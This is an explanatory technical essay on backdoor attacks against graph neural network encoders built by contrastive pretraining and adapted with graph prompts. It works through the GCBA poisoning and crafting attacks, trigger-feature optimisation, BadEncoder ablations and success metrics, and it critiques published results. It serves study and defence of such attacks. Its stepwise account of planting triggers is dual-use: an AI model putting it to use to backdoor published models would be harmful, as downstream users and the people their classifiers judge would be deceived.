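# Backdoors in graph contrastive pretraining and graph prompt learning

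## Graph encoders, contrastive pretraining and graph prompts

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data in which both the items and their connections matter, such as papers that cite each other, accounts linked by payments, or atoms that share bonds. Labels for such data are expensive, so developers often pretrain a GNN on an unlabelled graph, commonly with graph contrastive learning, and publish the pretrained model. Other people download it and adapt it to their own tasks with a few labelled examples. One way to adapt it is graph prompt learning, in which the user leaves the GNN unchanged and learns a small addition to its input or hidden layers.

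A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give an attacker's chosen answer to any input containing a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model handles all other inputs normally. In *Graph Contrastive Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) give the example of a GNN that classifies the users of a credit network as high or low credit. An attacker with a backdoor could make the model classify a low-credit user as high-credit at will, and whoever had downloaded the model would find nothing unusual in ordinary tests.

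### From node features to embeddings

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each node usually has a list of numbers called its features. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and the features typically record which words a paper contains. Cora, a standard test graph, has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links, 1,433 features per paper and seven subject classes.

A GNN turns this into one vector per node by message passing: each node repeatedly combines its own vector with those of its neighbours. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GraphPrompt*, write one layer as

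$$h_v^{l} = \mathrm{Aggr}\left(h_v^{l-1}, \{h_u^{l-1} : u \in N_v\}; \theta^l\right)$$

Here $h_v^l$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $l$, $N_v$ is the set of its neighbours, $\theta^l$ is the layer's learned weights, and Aggr is whatever combining rule the encoder uses. The starting vector $h_v^0$ is the node's features.

In a small example, four papers form a chain, A–B–C–D, and each has two features: whether it contains the word "neural" and whether it contains "protein". Aggr is a plain average over a node and its neighbours, with no learned weights.

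| Node | Features | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (5/6, 1/6) |
| B | (1, 0) | (2/3, 1/3) | (2/3, 1/3) |
| C | (0, 1) | (1/3, 2/3) | (1/3, 2/3) |
| D | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1/6, 5/6) |

After one layer, the vector of A reflects only A and B. After two layers, it also includes a little "protein" from C, which is two steps away. The final vector is the node's embedding, and the pretrained network that computes it is the encoder. A real encoder also multiplies the vectors by a learned weight matrix and applies a nonlinear function at every layer. An operation called the readout sums or averages the node embeddings to produce one vector for a whole graph.

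If we attach a fifth node with features (0, 1) to A, A's embedding after one layer is (2/3, 1/3) instead of (1, 0), even though A's own features and the encoder haven't changed. The attacks in this literature rely on this ability to change a node's embedding through its neighbors.

### Contrastive pretraining

Without labels, the encoder needs some other signal to learn from. Contrastive learning manufactures one. GRACE, the method that Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Deep Graph Contrastive Representation Learning*, is a good example because it has few parts. At every training step it makes two altered copies of the graph, called views. In each view it deletes every edge with some fixed probability and sets a random selection of features to zero for all nodes. On Cora the deletion probabilities are 0.2 for one view and 0.4 for the other, and the masking probabilities 0.3 and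 0.4. The encoder computes embeddings for both views, and training adjusts its weights so that the two embeddings of the same node agree while those of different nodes move apart. (An edge between a trigger and its victim may vanish from one view and stay in the other, which turns out to matter a good deal.)

The usual way to put this into a formula is the InfoNCE loss, which Zhang and colleagues write for node $i$ as

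$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_i^1,\,u_i^2)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_i^1,\,u_i^2)/\tau} + \sum_{k \neq i} e^{\mathrm{sim}(u_i^1,\,u_k^2)/\tau}}$$

The vectors $u_i^1$ and $u_i^2$ are the embeddings of node $i$ in view 1 and view 2, and they form the positive pair. For each other node $k$, the view 2 embedding $u_k^2$ forms a negative pair with $u_i^1$. The function sim measures similarity, usually as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which ranges from −1 to 1. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss, and log is the natural logarithm.

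Suppose the positive pair has similarity 0.9, two negative pairs have 0.1 and −0.2, and $\tau$ is 0.5. The three exponentials are $e^{1.8} \approx 6.05$, $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ and $e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$. The fraction is 6.05 / 7.94 ≈ 0.76, and the loss is about 0.27. If the positive pair's similarity were only 0.1, the fraction would fall to 0.39 and the loss would rise to about 0.94. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss across all nodes, and the calculation uses no labels.

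GRACE itself uses a slightly different loss. It also counts the other nodes of the same view as negatives, and it passes the embeddings through a small extra network before comparing them. Attack papers mostly draw on a short list of pretraining methods:

- GRACE contrasts nodes across two views with randomly deleted edges and masked features.
- GCA keeps that scheme but deletes unimportant edges and features more often than important ones.
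- CCA-SSG aligns the two embeddings of each node and discourages redundancy between embedding dimensions, with no negative pairs.
- GraphCL contrasts whole graphs instead of nodes, again under different augmentations.
- SimGRACE also works on whole graphs, but perturbs the weights of the encoder and leaves the graph alone.
- DGI trains the encoder to tell the nodes of the real graph from those of a copy with shuffled features, by comparing each with a summary vector of the graph.

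### Fitting an encoder to a task

An encoder needs a classifier to turn its embeddings into labels. The approach that takes the least computation is linear probing, which keeps the encoder's weights fixed and trains a linear classifier on its embeddings. Zhu and colleagues tested GRACE this way, with labels for 10% of the nodes in each citation network, and reached 83.3% accuracy on Cora, against 82.8% for a GNN trained with labels from the start. On a set of protein-interaction graphs, GRACE did much worse than the GNN trained with labels, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 73.6 against 96.9, so pretraining without labels does not always match supervised training.

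Fine-tuning also changes weights that came with the encoder, though papers differ on how many. *ProG* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of prompt methods, uses the term for adjusting some or all of the parameters, while *All in One* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes it as tuning the last layer. The difference matters for backdoors because fine-tuning cannot remove anything from layers it leaves unchanged.

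Prompting leaves the whole encoder frozen. It is meant to address the mismatch between pretraining and the new task. An encoder trained to match views or predict links may be a poor starting point for classifying molecules, for example, and with few labels, fine-tuning can work worse than training from scratch. A graph prompt modifies the encoder's input or its output embeddings so that the new task more closely resembles the pretraining task. Prompts can be vectors or small graphs.

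GraphPrompt uses a vector prompt. To classify a node, it multiplies the embeddings of the node and its surroundings by a learned vector $p$, dimension by dimension, and sums the results. In the four-paper example, the one-layer embeddings of A and B add up to (5/3, 1/3). A prompt vector of (0.5, 2) turns this into (5/6, 2/3), which gives "protein" much more weight. The method then averages these sums over the labelled examples of each class and assigns a new node to the class with the most similar average, so it needs no separate classifier. On the image-sharing network Flickr, Liu and colleagues learned only 96 parameters, compared with 22,183 for a conventional GNN trained from start to finish. They pretrained with link prediction, but the prompt vector also works with contrastive encoders.

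GPPT, an earlier method, recasts node classification as link prediction. According to *One Prompt Fits All* (2025), it uses a "structure token", which summarises the target node and its neighbours, and "task tokens", vectors that represent the classes. GPPT predicts the class whose task token is most likely to link to the structure token. Only the task tokens change during adaptation, according to *Preserving Geometric Integrity in Graph Prompting via Measure-Constrained Optimal Transport* (2026).

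All-in-One learns a small graph. It first cuts out the neighbourhood of the target node, so that classifying the node becomes classifying a little graph, which suits encoders that GraphCL or SimGRACE has pretrained. It then inserts a prompt graph of perhaps ten nodes, or tokens, each with a learned vector $p_k$ as long as a node's features. How strongly token $k$ attaches to node $i$ depends on the match between $p_k$ and the node's features $x_i$:

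$$\hat{x}_i = x_i + \sum_k w_{ik}\, p_k, \qquad w_{ik} = \sigma(p_k \cdot x_i) \text{ if this exceeds } \delta, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\delta$ is a threshold. With a single token (2, −1) and a threshold of 0.5, paper A gets a weight of 0.88 and its features move from (1, 0) to about (2.76, −0.88). Paper C gets 0.27, which is below the threshold, and stays put. So the "subgraph" acts, in this formula at least, as a selective edit of node features. Sun and colleagues usually train a small classifier, the task header, along with the prompt, but also describe a version without one.

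| Method | Frozen | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | Encoder | Linear classifier |
| Fine-tuning | Whatever the user leaves alone, possibly nothing | Some or all encoder weights, usually with a classifier |
| GraphPrompt | Encoder | One vector, applied at the readout |
| GPPT | Encoder | Task tokens for the classes |
| All-in-One | Encoder | Token vectors, optionally the links between them, and usually a task header |

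The survey *Graph Prompt Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presented ProG, an open-source Python library that includes all three prompt methods. But *Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning* (Lyu, Qian and colleagues, 2024) appears to use "ProG" to mean the All-in-One method.

Studies differ on whether prompts beat a plain classifier. With one labelled node per class on Cora, Zi and colleagues report 56.7% accuracy for GraphPrompt, 52.4% for All-in-One and 43.2% for GPPT, against 52.6% for fine-tuning. Each figure is the best over six pretraining methods, so these are upper bounds. *Edge Prompt Tuning for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) fixes the pretraining method to GraphCL and allows five labelled nodes per class. In that setting, GraphPrompt gets 55.7% and a classifier alone gets 53.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs, while All-in-One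 drops to 38.0%. The case for prompts therefore rests more on adapting models with few resources than on reliably better accuracy.

### A backdoor with labels

The first backdoors in GNNs targeted supervised training. For example, a lender might train a GNN on 1,000 accounts labelled "low credit" or "high credit", using data that an attacker can tamper with. The attacker picks 20 low-credit accounts, connects a new account with unusual features to each, and changes the 20 labels to "high credit". The GNN learns to treat a neighbour with these features as evidence of high credit, because that is the easiest way to reduce the loss on the 20 accounts. Later the attacker connects a similar account to another low-credit user. Message passing carries the unusual features into that user's embedding, and the classifier predicts "high credit", the target class.

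Attack success rate and clean accuracy measure how well the attack works. If the model classifies 90 of 100 low-credit test accounts as high credit once they carry the trigger, the attack success rate is 90%. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on accounts without a trigger. The attacker wants it to stay the same as before the attack, since a drop might reveal the backdoor.

Published attacks differ mainly in the trigger. *Are You Using Reliable Graph Prompts?* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2024) summarises an early method, SBA, which attaches the same kind of subgraph everywhere, and UGBA, which generates a trigger for each node that resembles the node and so attracts less notice. Both depend on the changed labels. Contrastive pretraining has no labels to change, so an attacker must aim for a target embedding, a place in embedding space, and count on a later classifier to give that place the desired label.

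### Five places to attack

Zhang and colleagues divide the life of a contrastive encoder into data collection, training, publishing and inference. Adaptation, which happens between publishing and inference, should be a separate stage because attackers can strike there too.

1. Someone collects an unlabelled graph. Poisoning it can be as simple as publishing a dummy paper that ends up in a citation network, or opening an account on a social network.
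2. A developer trains the encoder. Lyu and colleagues assume that this developer is the attacker, who controls all of pretraining but knows nothing about the tasks that users will have.
3. The developer publishes the encoder. An attacker can download a clean copy, alter its weights and republish it. If users verify the file with a checksum, the attacker can still search the unaltered encoder for a trigger that happens to work.
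4. A user adapts the encoder, perhaps with a prompt or task header from a third party. Lin and colleagues note that learned graph prompts are hard for users to interpret, unlike most text prompts for language models. Song, Singh and Palanisamy (2024), in *Krait*, worry about services built on the ProG library, whose developers could poison the user's training graph or tamper with the prompts.
5. The finished system classifies new inputs, and the attacker attaches the trigger to one of them. No backdoor does any harm without this step. An attacker who cannot add a node or an edge to the graph at this point has wasted the earlier effort.

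## What a backdoor is when pretraining uses no labels

The backdoor of an encoder ties the trigger to a target embedding instead of a label. Let $f$ be the clean encoder, $f'$ the encoder that the user receives, $v$ a node, and $v \oplus t$ the same node with the trigger $t$ attached. The encoder $f'$ has a backdoor with target embedding $e^*$ if, for nearly every node,

$$f'(v \oplus t) \approx e^* \quad \text{and} \quad f'(v) \approx f(v)$$

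where ≈ usually means a high cosine similarity. Triggered nodes all land near $e^*$, wherever they were before, and clean nodes stay put. Zhang and colleagues train an encoder towards both conditions in one version of GCBA, their set of attacks on graph contrastive learning, and a few nodes of the target class supply $e^*$.

The condition on clean nodes must be looser if the attacker poisons the pretraining data, because there is then no clean version of the same encoder to compare with. Two encoders trained separately can be equally good and still give the same node quite different vectors, since rotating all embeddings together doesn't change their cosine similarities. *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which poisons collections of images, requires only that a classifier built on the backdoored encoder be about as accurate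 on clean inputs as one built on a clean encoder. If the attacker doesn't change the weights, $f'$ and $f$ are the same network and the condition holds automatically. For a backdoored prompt, $f'$ has to mean the frozen encoder and the prompt together.

### Related attacks

According to the geometric description in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a supervised backdoor manipulates decision boundaries, while a label-free one manipulates the arrangement of the embeddings. When the attacker in the lending example changed 20 labels, the boundary between low and high credit shifted to accommodate the trigger. An encoder has no such boundary at the time of the attack, because the user draws it later with clean labels.

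Some poisoning attacks only make a model worse. This breaks the condition on clean nodes, and the user will probably notice. Other attacks alter one chosen input, such as the links of a single account that a lender is about to assess. The attacker has to start again for the next account, whereas a backdoor works on any input that carries the trigger.

This last distinction is less clear when the attacker searches an unaltered encoder for a trigger, because nobody has planted anything. The result resembles a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that fools a model on most inputs. Zhang and colleagues call it a natural backdoor. The definition above covers it, since one trigger still moves arbitrary nodes to the same place.

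### Why a classifier inherits the backdoor

The user's classifier has never seen the trigger during training. It inherits the backdoor anyway if four premises hold:

1. The triggered embedding lies near embeddings of the target class.
2. The classifier separates that class with a margin, so that the target class's score there is clearly higher than every other score.
3. The encoder still computes the embeddings that it computed when the attacker prepared the trigger.
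4. The user's task includes the target class.

For a linear classifier, we can work out how near is near enough. The classifier gives class $j$ the score $w_j \cdot z + b_j$, where $z$ is an embedding, $w_j$ the learned weights for that class and $b_j$ a constant, and it predicts the class with the highest score. The gap between the target class $c$ and another class $j$ is

$$g_j(z) = (w_c - w_j) \cdot z + b_c - b_j$$

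Now let $r$ be the embedding of a genuine member of the target class, and $z$ the embedding of a triggered node. If we subtract one gap from the other, the constants cancel:

$$g_j(z) - g_j(r) = (w_c - w_j) \cdot (z - r)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. Moving from $r$ to $z$ therefore changes the gap by at most $\lVert w_c - w_j \rVert \, \lVert z - r \rVert$. The triggered node is sure to get the target class if, for every other class $j$,

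$$\lVert z - r \rVert < \frac{g_j(r)}{\lVert w_c - w_j \rVert}$$

Suppose a user sorts papers into security, systems and machine learning, and the attacker's target label is "security". The embeddings have two dimensions, the constants are zero, and a genuine security paper has the embedding $r$ = (0.6, 0.8).

| Class | Weights | Score at $r$ | Gap to security | Length of weight difference | Safe distance |
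|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | (2, 2) | 2.8 | – | – | – |
| Systems | (−1, −2) | −2.2 | 5.0 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Machine learning | (2, 0) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.8 |

Any triggered paper whose embedding is within 0.8 of $r$ is classified as security. If the trigger moves a systems paper to (0.8, 0.6), the distance is about 0.28, so the gap to machine learning can shrink by at most 0.57. It shrinks by 0.4, from 1.6 to 1.2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An embedding of (0.6, 3) is 2.2 away from $r$ and is still classified as security, because it lies further from the boundary. For embeddings of length 1, a distance of 0.8 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.68, so in this example the attacker doesn't have to be very precise.

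Research on adversarial robustness uses the same kind of bound for the opposite purpose. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proves that a prediction survives a perturbation $\epsilon$ if the margin is at least $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert$, where $L$ is the classifier's Lipschitz constant, a limit on how far its outputs can move per unit of change in the input. A wide margin normally protects the user, but with a backdoored encoder it helps the attacker, because a trigger that slightly misses $e^*$ still works. The Lipschitz version also extends the argument to non-linear classifiers.

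The attacker can't check the inequality in advance because the weights belong to a classifier that doesn't exist yet. The attacker can only make the distance small and hope for a wide margin.

### When a premise fails

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) tests a backdoor without nearness or without a margin. The attack retrains a clean image encoder with three loss terms. One pulls triggered images towards a reference image from the target class, one keeps the reference where the clean encoder put it, and one keeps clean images in general where they were. Jia and colleagues removed each term in turn, using an encoder pretrained on CIFAR10 and a classifier built for STL10. Both datasets contain photographs in ten classes.

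| Loss term removed | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 99.7% |
| Pull towards the reference | 76.5% | 9.5% |
| Hold the reference in place | 75.9% | 59.2% |
| Hold clean images in place | 50.1% | 9.1% |

Without the pull, triggered images don't get near the target class, and the ASR is about chance for ten classes. Removing either of the other terms damages the margin. Triggered images can still end up close to the reference, but the classifier may no longer put the reference in the target class. So the term that hides the attack from the user is also necessary for the attack to work.

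Data poisoning has the same weakness. In CorruptEncoder, an attack by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, the trigger can move the reference object's vector away from the rest of its class. Adding poisoned images that tie the reference objects to other members of the class raised the ASR on one set of 100 image classes from 89.9% to 97.8%. In graphs, closeness also depends on the victim's neighbours. If an encoder takes a plain average of each node and its neighbours, a single trigger node attached to a node with 40 neighbours makes up only 1/42 of that node's vector after one layer.

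Fine-tuning the encoder can move $z$ and $r$ apart. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, point out that the user's data contain no triggers, so nothing in the new training maintains the link between trigger and target. A prompt can also move $z$ and $r$ apart, even though the weights stay frozen. In the security example, $z$ and $r$ differ by (0.2, −0.2). If GraphPrompt multiplies both by a prompt vector of (0.5, 2), the difference becomes (0.1, −0.4), and the distance grows from 0.28 to 0.41.

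If the user's task lacks the target class, the classifier assigns triggered inputs to whichever class covers $e^*$. Wang and colleagues therefore aim for the target class only in tasks that include it. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025), a study of backdoor removal, adds the target class to any test dataset that lacks it. This is reasonable for testing a defence, but a real attacker would have to hope that the user's task includes the target class.

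### Attackers by access and knowledge

*FIDA* (2026), which presents an attack on facial encoders, divides backdoor attacks on self-supervised learning into data poisoning and model injection. Graph attacks need more categories, because some attackers change neither the data nor the encoder. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents one such attack, GFM-BA, on encoders pretrained on several domains for use on unseen ones. The attacker controls pretraining but leaves the encoder's weights clean, and trains a generator to produce triggers for that encoder.

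| Access | Attack | Knowledge of the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | GCBA poisoning, by Zhang and colleagues | The target class and some nodes that belong to it |
| Encoder weights | GCBA crafting, by Zhang and colleagues | The target class and a few example nodes |
| All of pretraining, including the weights | CrossBA, by Lyu and colleagues | None |
| Reads the encoder but changes nothing | GCBA natural backdoor, by Zhang and colleagues | The target class and a few example nodes |
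| All of pretraining, but leaves the weights clean | GFM-BA, by Luo and colleagues | None beforehand, then feedback from trial queries |
| Prompt | Krait, by Song and colleagues | The label that the attacker wants |
| Prompt and task header | TGPA, by Lin and colleagues | Task, data, labels and prompt method |

Attackers with more access to pretraining tend to know less about the downstream task. The CrossBA attacker has the most access and the least knowledge of the task. The TGPA attacker is at the other extreme, knowing the whole task but not how the encoder was pretrained or on what data. The GCBA poisoner doesn't even know which contrastive method the developer will choose, but does know which class to target.

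### Chosen and unchosen labels

An attacker who doesn't know the classes can still make the encoder map all triggered inputs to one point in the embedding space. CrossBA uses the embedding of the trigger graph as this target, $e^*$, and training pushes triggered graphs away from clean ones. The "target class" is whichever class the user's classifier assigns to that point, so the label is fixed but the attacker doesn't choose it. Lyu and colleagues count an attack as successful when a triggered input is assigned this class.

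A trigger that always produces "low credit" has a 100% ASR by this count, but it is useless to the borrower who wants to appear creditworthy. Luo and colleagues therefore distinguish a target-uncontrolled attack, which needs only to produce some fixed class, from a target-controlled attack, which must produce the label the attacker specified. If the attacker wants each of Cora's seven classes in turn and the trigger always yields the same one, the uncontrolled success rate is 100%, but the controlled rate is one in seven, or 14.3%.

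An attack that cannot control the label is much weaker than one that can, unless any wrong label serves the attacker's purpose. Luo and colleagues argue that such an attack degenerates into a form of adversarial evasion, but this seems too dismissive, since the encoder still meets the definition of a backdoor and the trigger is reusable.

A target embedding chosen by hand may not match the class the attacker wants. Wang and colleagues looked at NeuBA, an earlier attack that ties triggers to several artificial output vectors, and found that none of these vectors covered the "dog" class of CIFAR10. Dog photographs from the internet did land in the same region as the dataset's own dogs, so an attacker who can guess a likely class can collect examples of it without seeing the user's data. GFM-BA instead prepares several target embeddings, and the attacker uses trial queries to find which one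 gives the desired label.

### Counting successes

The ASR counts a triggered input as a success even if the classifier would have put it in the target class anyway. Jia and colleagues tested this by attaching their trigger to images of house numbers and running them through a clean encoder. The classifier labelled 37.5% of them as the target digit, which was also the most common one. With the backdoored encoder the figure was 99.1%, so the attack clearly had an effect. Weaker attacks can seem effective only because the baseline isn't subtracted. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) reports a retest of several image attacks on CIFAR10, where the random baseline is around 10%. PoisonedEncoder never exceeded that baseline, and SSL-Backdoor reached only about 13% with one of the pretraining methods.

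Zhang and colleagues use a different correction, the flipping rate, which leaves out inputs that the model already assigns to the target class without a trigger. Suppose the model assigns 80 of 100 test nodes to that class without a trigger, and adding the trigger keeps those 80 there and moves 15 of the other 20 into it. The ASR is 95%, but the flipping rate is 15/20, or 75%.

Something close to this happened on DBLP, a citation network of 17,716 papers in four classes. GCBA poisoning with GRACE had an ASR of 95.3% and a flipping rate of 73.3%. If the trigger moved no nodes out of the target class, these figures imply that about 82% of the tested nodes were already in it. Using a randomly chosen node as the trigger gave an ASR of 88.2% without flipping any predictions. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a graph attention network, an encoder that learns how much weight to give each neighbour,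 the poisoning attack had an ASR of 95.1% but a flipping rate of only 50.0%. On Cora, the two rates were nearly equal, at 96.2% and 95.9%.

Zhang and colleagues blame the DBLP gap on nodes that the clean classifier misclassifies. This is a little odd, since they report a clean accuracy of about 82% for GRACE on DBLP. Perhaps the tested nodes included genuine members of the target class, or were an unrepresentative sample.

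Comparison with the baseline of Jia and colleagues shows how much tampering with the encoder added, because the trigger is present in both measurements. The flipping rate measures the effect of the whole attack compared with using no trigger, so it also works for natural backdoors, which attack a clean encoder. Lyu and colleagues and Luo and colleagues report ASR and clean accuracy but no flipping rate. This omission is a particular problem when the attacker does not choose the label, because the class that covers the target embedding may also be the one the classifier predicts most often.

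## Planting a backdoor when the target class is known

GCBA, a set of attacks by Zhang and colleagues, was the first to put a backdoor into graph contrastive learning. In its poisoning and crafting attacks, the trigger is a single new node with one edge to the victim, and the attacker must be able to recognise members of the target class.

### Poisoning the pretraining graph

The poisoning attacker starts with a clean graph, works out which features the trigger node should have, and attaches a node with those features to 10% of the nodes in the target class. The attacker then publishes the graph and waits for a developer to pretrain an encoder on it.

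The developer uses no labels and the attacker changes none, but the attacker has to know which nodes belong to the target class in order to add triggers only to those. An average class in Cora has 387 papers, so the attacker would need to identify about 39 papers on security, for example, which anyone can do by reading abstracts. The lending example is harder because the attacker needs to know which accounts have high credit, which is what the lender wants a model to predict.

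In GCBA, the augmentations connect the trigger with the target class, as changed labels do in a supervised attack. Suppose the attacker has attached a trigger to a security paper, and random edge deletion removes the connecting edge from only one of the two views. Training then pulls the embedding of the paper with its trigger towards the embedding of the same paper without it, which is an ordinary security embedding. When this happens across many security papers, the encoder can learn to map the trigger itself to the security region. An experiment in which Zhang and colleagues controlled the augmentations supports this account. They also cite an earlier attack on image encoders that stamped its trigger only on pictures of the target class and worked much less well than supervised backdoors.

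### The search for trigger features

The word features of a citation network are all 0 or 1. Gradient descent makes small continuous adjustments, so it can't directly add a word by changing a feature from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues instead optimise how strongly to flip each feature.

They begin with the features $\delta_0$ of a randomly chosen real node and write the trigger's features as

$$\delta = \delta_0 + (1 - 2\delta_0) \odot \mathrm{top}_K\big(\sigma(\tau\phi)\big)$$

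Here $\phi$ contains one adjustable number per feature, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ turns each into a flip value between 0 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The factor $1 - 2\delta_0$ is 1 where the base feature is 0 and −1 where it is 1, so a full flip adds a missing word or deletes a present one. The function $\mathrm{top}_K$ keeps the $K$ largest flip values and sets the rest to zero. The temperature $\tau$, which has a different purpose from the temperature in the InfoNCE loss, rises during the search and pushes the flip values towards 0 or 1.

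With four words and $K = 2$, the calculation looks like this:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base features $\delta_0$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Adjustable numbers $\phi$ | −2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Flip values at $\tau = 1$ | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Two largest flip values | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Trigger at $\tau = 1$ | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Trigger at $\tau = 5$ | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.01 |

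At the higher temperature the trigger is practically binary. It has gained word 2 and lost word 4.

To find good values of $\phi$, the attacker needs an encoder to test triggers on, and the developer's doesn't exist yet. The attacker therefore trains a surrogate encoder with weights $\theta$ on the poisoned graph $G'$, and adjusts the trigger along with it:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\delta} \; L_{\text{contrastive}}(G') \quad \text{with } \delta \in \{0,1\}^d$$

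where $d$ is the number of features. This is the ordinary pretraining loss. It contains no term for the attack's actual purpose, because during the search the trigger is attached only to members of the target class. The attacker never checks whether a triggered systems paper lands among the security papers, and has to hope that what the encoder learns on one class carries over to the others.

The feature budget, $K/d$, is the largest fraction of features the attacker may flip. For poisoning, the default is 0.3, or about 430 of Cora's 1,433 words. A real Cora paper contains only about 18 of these words, so nearly all of the flips add a word. A trigger that uses its full budget therefore looks like a paper with more than twenty times the usual vocabulary, and a developer who counted the words per paper would probably find it. Clean accuracy doesn't measure how conspicuous a trigger is.

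### How well poisoning works

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three citation networks (Cora, CiteSeer and DBLP) and two social networks (BlogCatalog and Flickr), with one fixed target class for each. They pretrained with GRACE, GCA and CCA-SSG, and attached the trigger to one test node at a time so that it couldn't affect the results for neighbouring nodes. The ASRs were as follows:

| Pretraining | Cora | CiteSeer | DBLP | BlogCatalog | Flickr |
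|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 96.2% | 94.6% | 95.3% | 100% | 97.4% |
| GCA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.6% | 93.9% |
| CCA-SSG | 73.3% | 83.3% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 85.5% |

Clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.6 points, and in several cases it rose slightly. The flipping rates were close to the attack success rates except on DBLP.

Two simpler triggers suggest where the success comes from. One copies an existing node and flips no features. The other uses the full feature budget but flips features at random.

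| Trigger | GRACE, Cora | CCA-SSG, Cora | GRACE, BlogCatalog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing node | 27.4% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Random flips | 90.3% | 44.9% | 49.4% |
| Optimised flips | 96.2% | 73.3% | 100% |

With GRACE on Cora, the search adds only 6 points to what a random bag of words achieves. Most of the effect there comes from the trigger being unusual, which makes it easy for the encoder to distinguish, and perhaps from its weight. A node with hundreds of nonzero features can dominate an average over neighbours if the features aren't normalised first. The search matters much more in the other two columns. A larger budget also helps. When Zhang and colleagues removed the limit, the ASR with CCA-SSG on Cora rose from 73.3% to 97.7%.

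The number of poisoned nodes seems to matter surprisingly little. Zhang and colleagues varied it between 1% and 15% of the target class, and the ASR did not change much. In an average Cora class, 1% is about four papers. Having to know the class of the poisoned nodes is therefore much less of a burden, even for the attacker in the lending example, who might own a few high-credit accounts.

In repeat tests with a graph attention network in place of the original encoder, poisoning with GRACE on Cora still reached 89.2%. But the GCA figures for the two architectures, including the changes in clean accuracy, are identical to the last decimal on all five datasets. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the evidence that poisoning works across architectures is weaker than it appears.

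### Retraining a published encoder

The crafting attacker downloads a clean encoder $f$ and fine-tunes all of it into a backdoored version $f'$, without access to the original pretraining graph. The attack needs a crafting set $C$ of arbitrary unlabelled nodes and a target set $R$ of a few nodes from the target class. To attack an encoder for citation networks, the attacker could collect some papers at random and pick out one or more about security by hand.

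The first loss pulls triggered nodes towards the target nodes:

$$L_{\text{bkd}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v \in C,\; r \in R}\; \mathrm{sim}\big(f'(v \oplus t),\, f'(r)\big)$$

The second keeps clean nodes where the original encoder put them:

$$L_{\text{clr}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v \in C \cup R}\; \mathrm{sim}\big(f'(v),\, f(v)\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The attacker minimises $L_{\text{bkd}} + \lambda L_{\text{clr}}$ over both the encoder's weights and the trigger's flip numbers $\phi$, where $\lambda$ sets how much keeping clean nodes in place matters relative to the backdoor loss. The target nodes appear in both losses because they could move too. BadEncoder prevents this movement with a separate term.

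Suppose triggered nodes start with an average similarity of 0.2 to the target nodes. Clean nodes start with a similarity of 1 to their old embeddings, which haven't changed yet. With $\lambda = 1$, the total loss is −0.2 − 1 = −1.2. If retraining raises the first similarity to 0.95 and lowers the second to 0.97, the loss falls to −1.92, a large improvement for the attacker. But a cosine similarity of 0.97 allows an angle of about 14 degrees between a clean node's old and new embeddings, which may be enough to move a borderline paper into another class.

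Something like this seems to happen. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of the crafting attack and, in brackets, the change in clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Pretraining | Cora | CiteSeer | DBLP | BlogCatalog | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 96.3% (−8.8) | 97.3% (−5.5) | 100% (+3.1) | 86.5% (−0.5) | 100% (−1.6) |
| GCA | 95.6% (−9.3) | 97.2% (−6.1) | 98.2% (−2.5) | 88.9% (−2.9) | 100% (−1.2) |
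| CCA-SSG | 92.5% (−9.8) | 99.2% (−5.3) | 97.2% (+4.3) | 81.8% (−4.2) | 100% (−1.4) |

Zhang and colleagues call the backdoor stealthy, but that is hard to accept for Cora. A clean GRACE encoder reaches 81.6% accuracy there in their tests, so a loss of 8.8 points would leave roughly 73%. Anyone who compared this with the published figure would suspect a problem with the encoder, though perhaps not a backdoor. On Flickr the loss is small enough to pass for ordinary variation. The gains on DBLP are strange, since no part of the attack is meant to improve the encoder, and they suggest that some of the other differences are partly noise.

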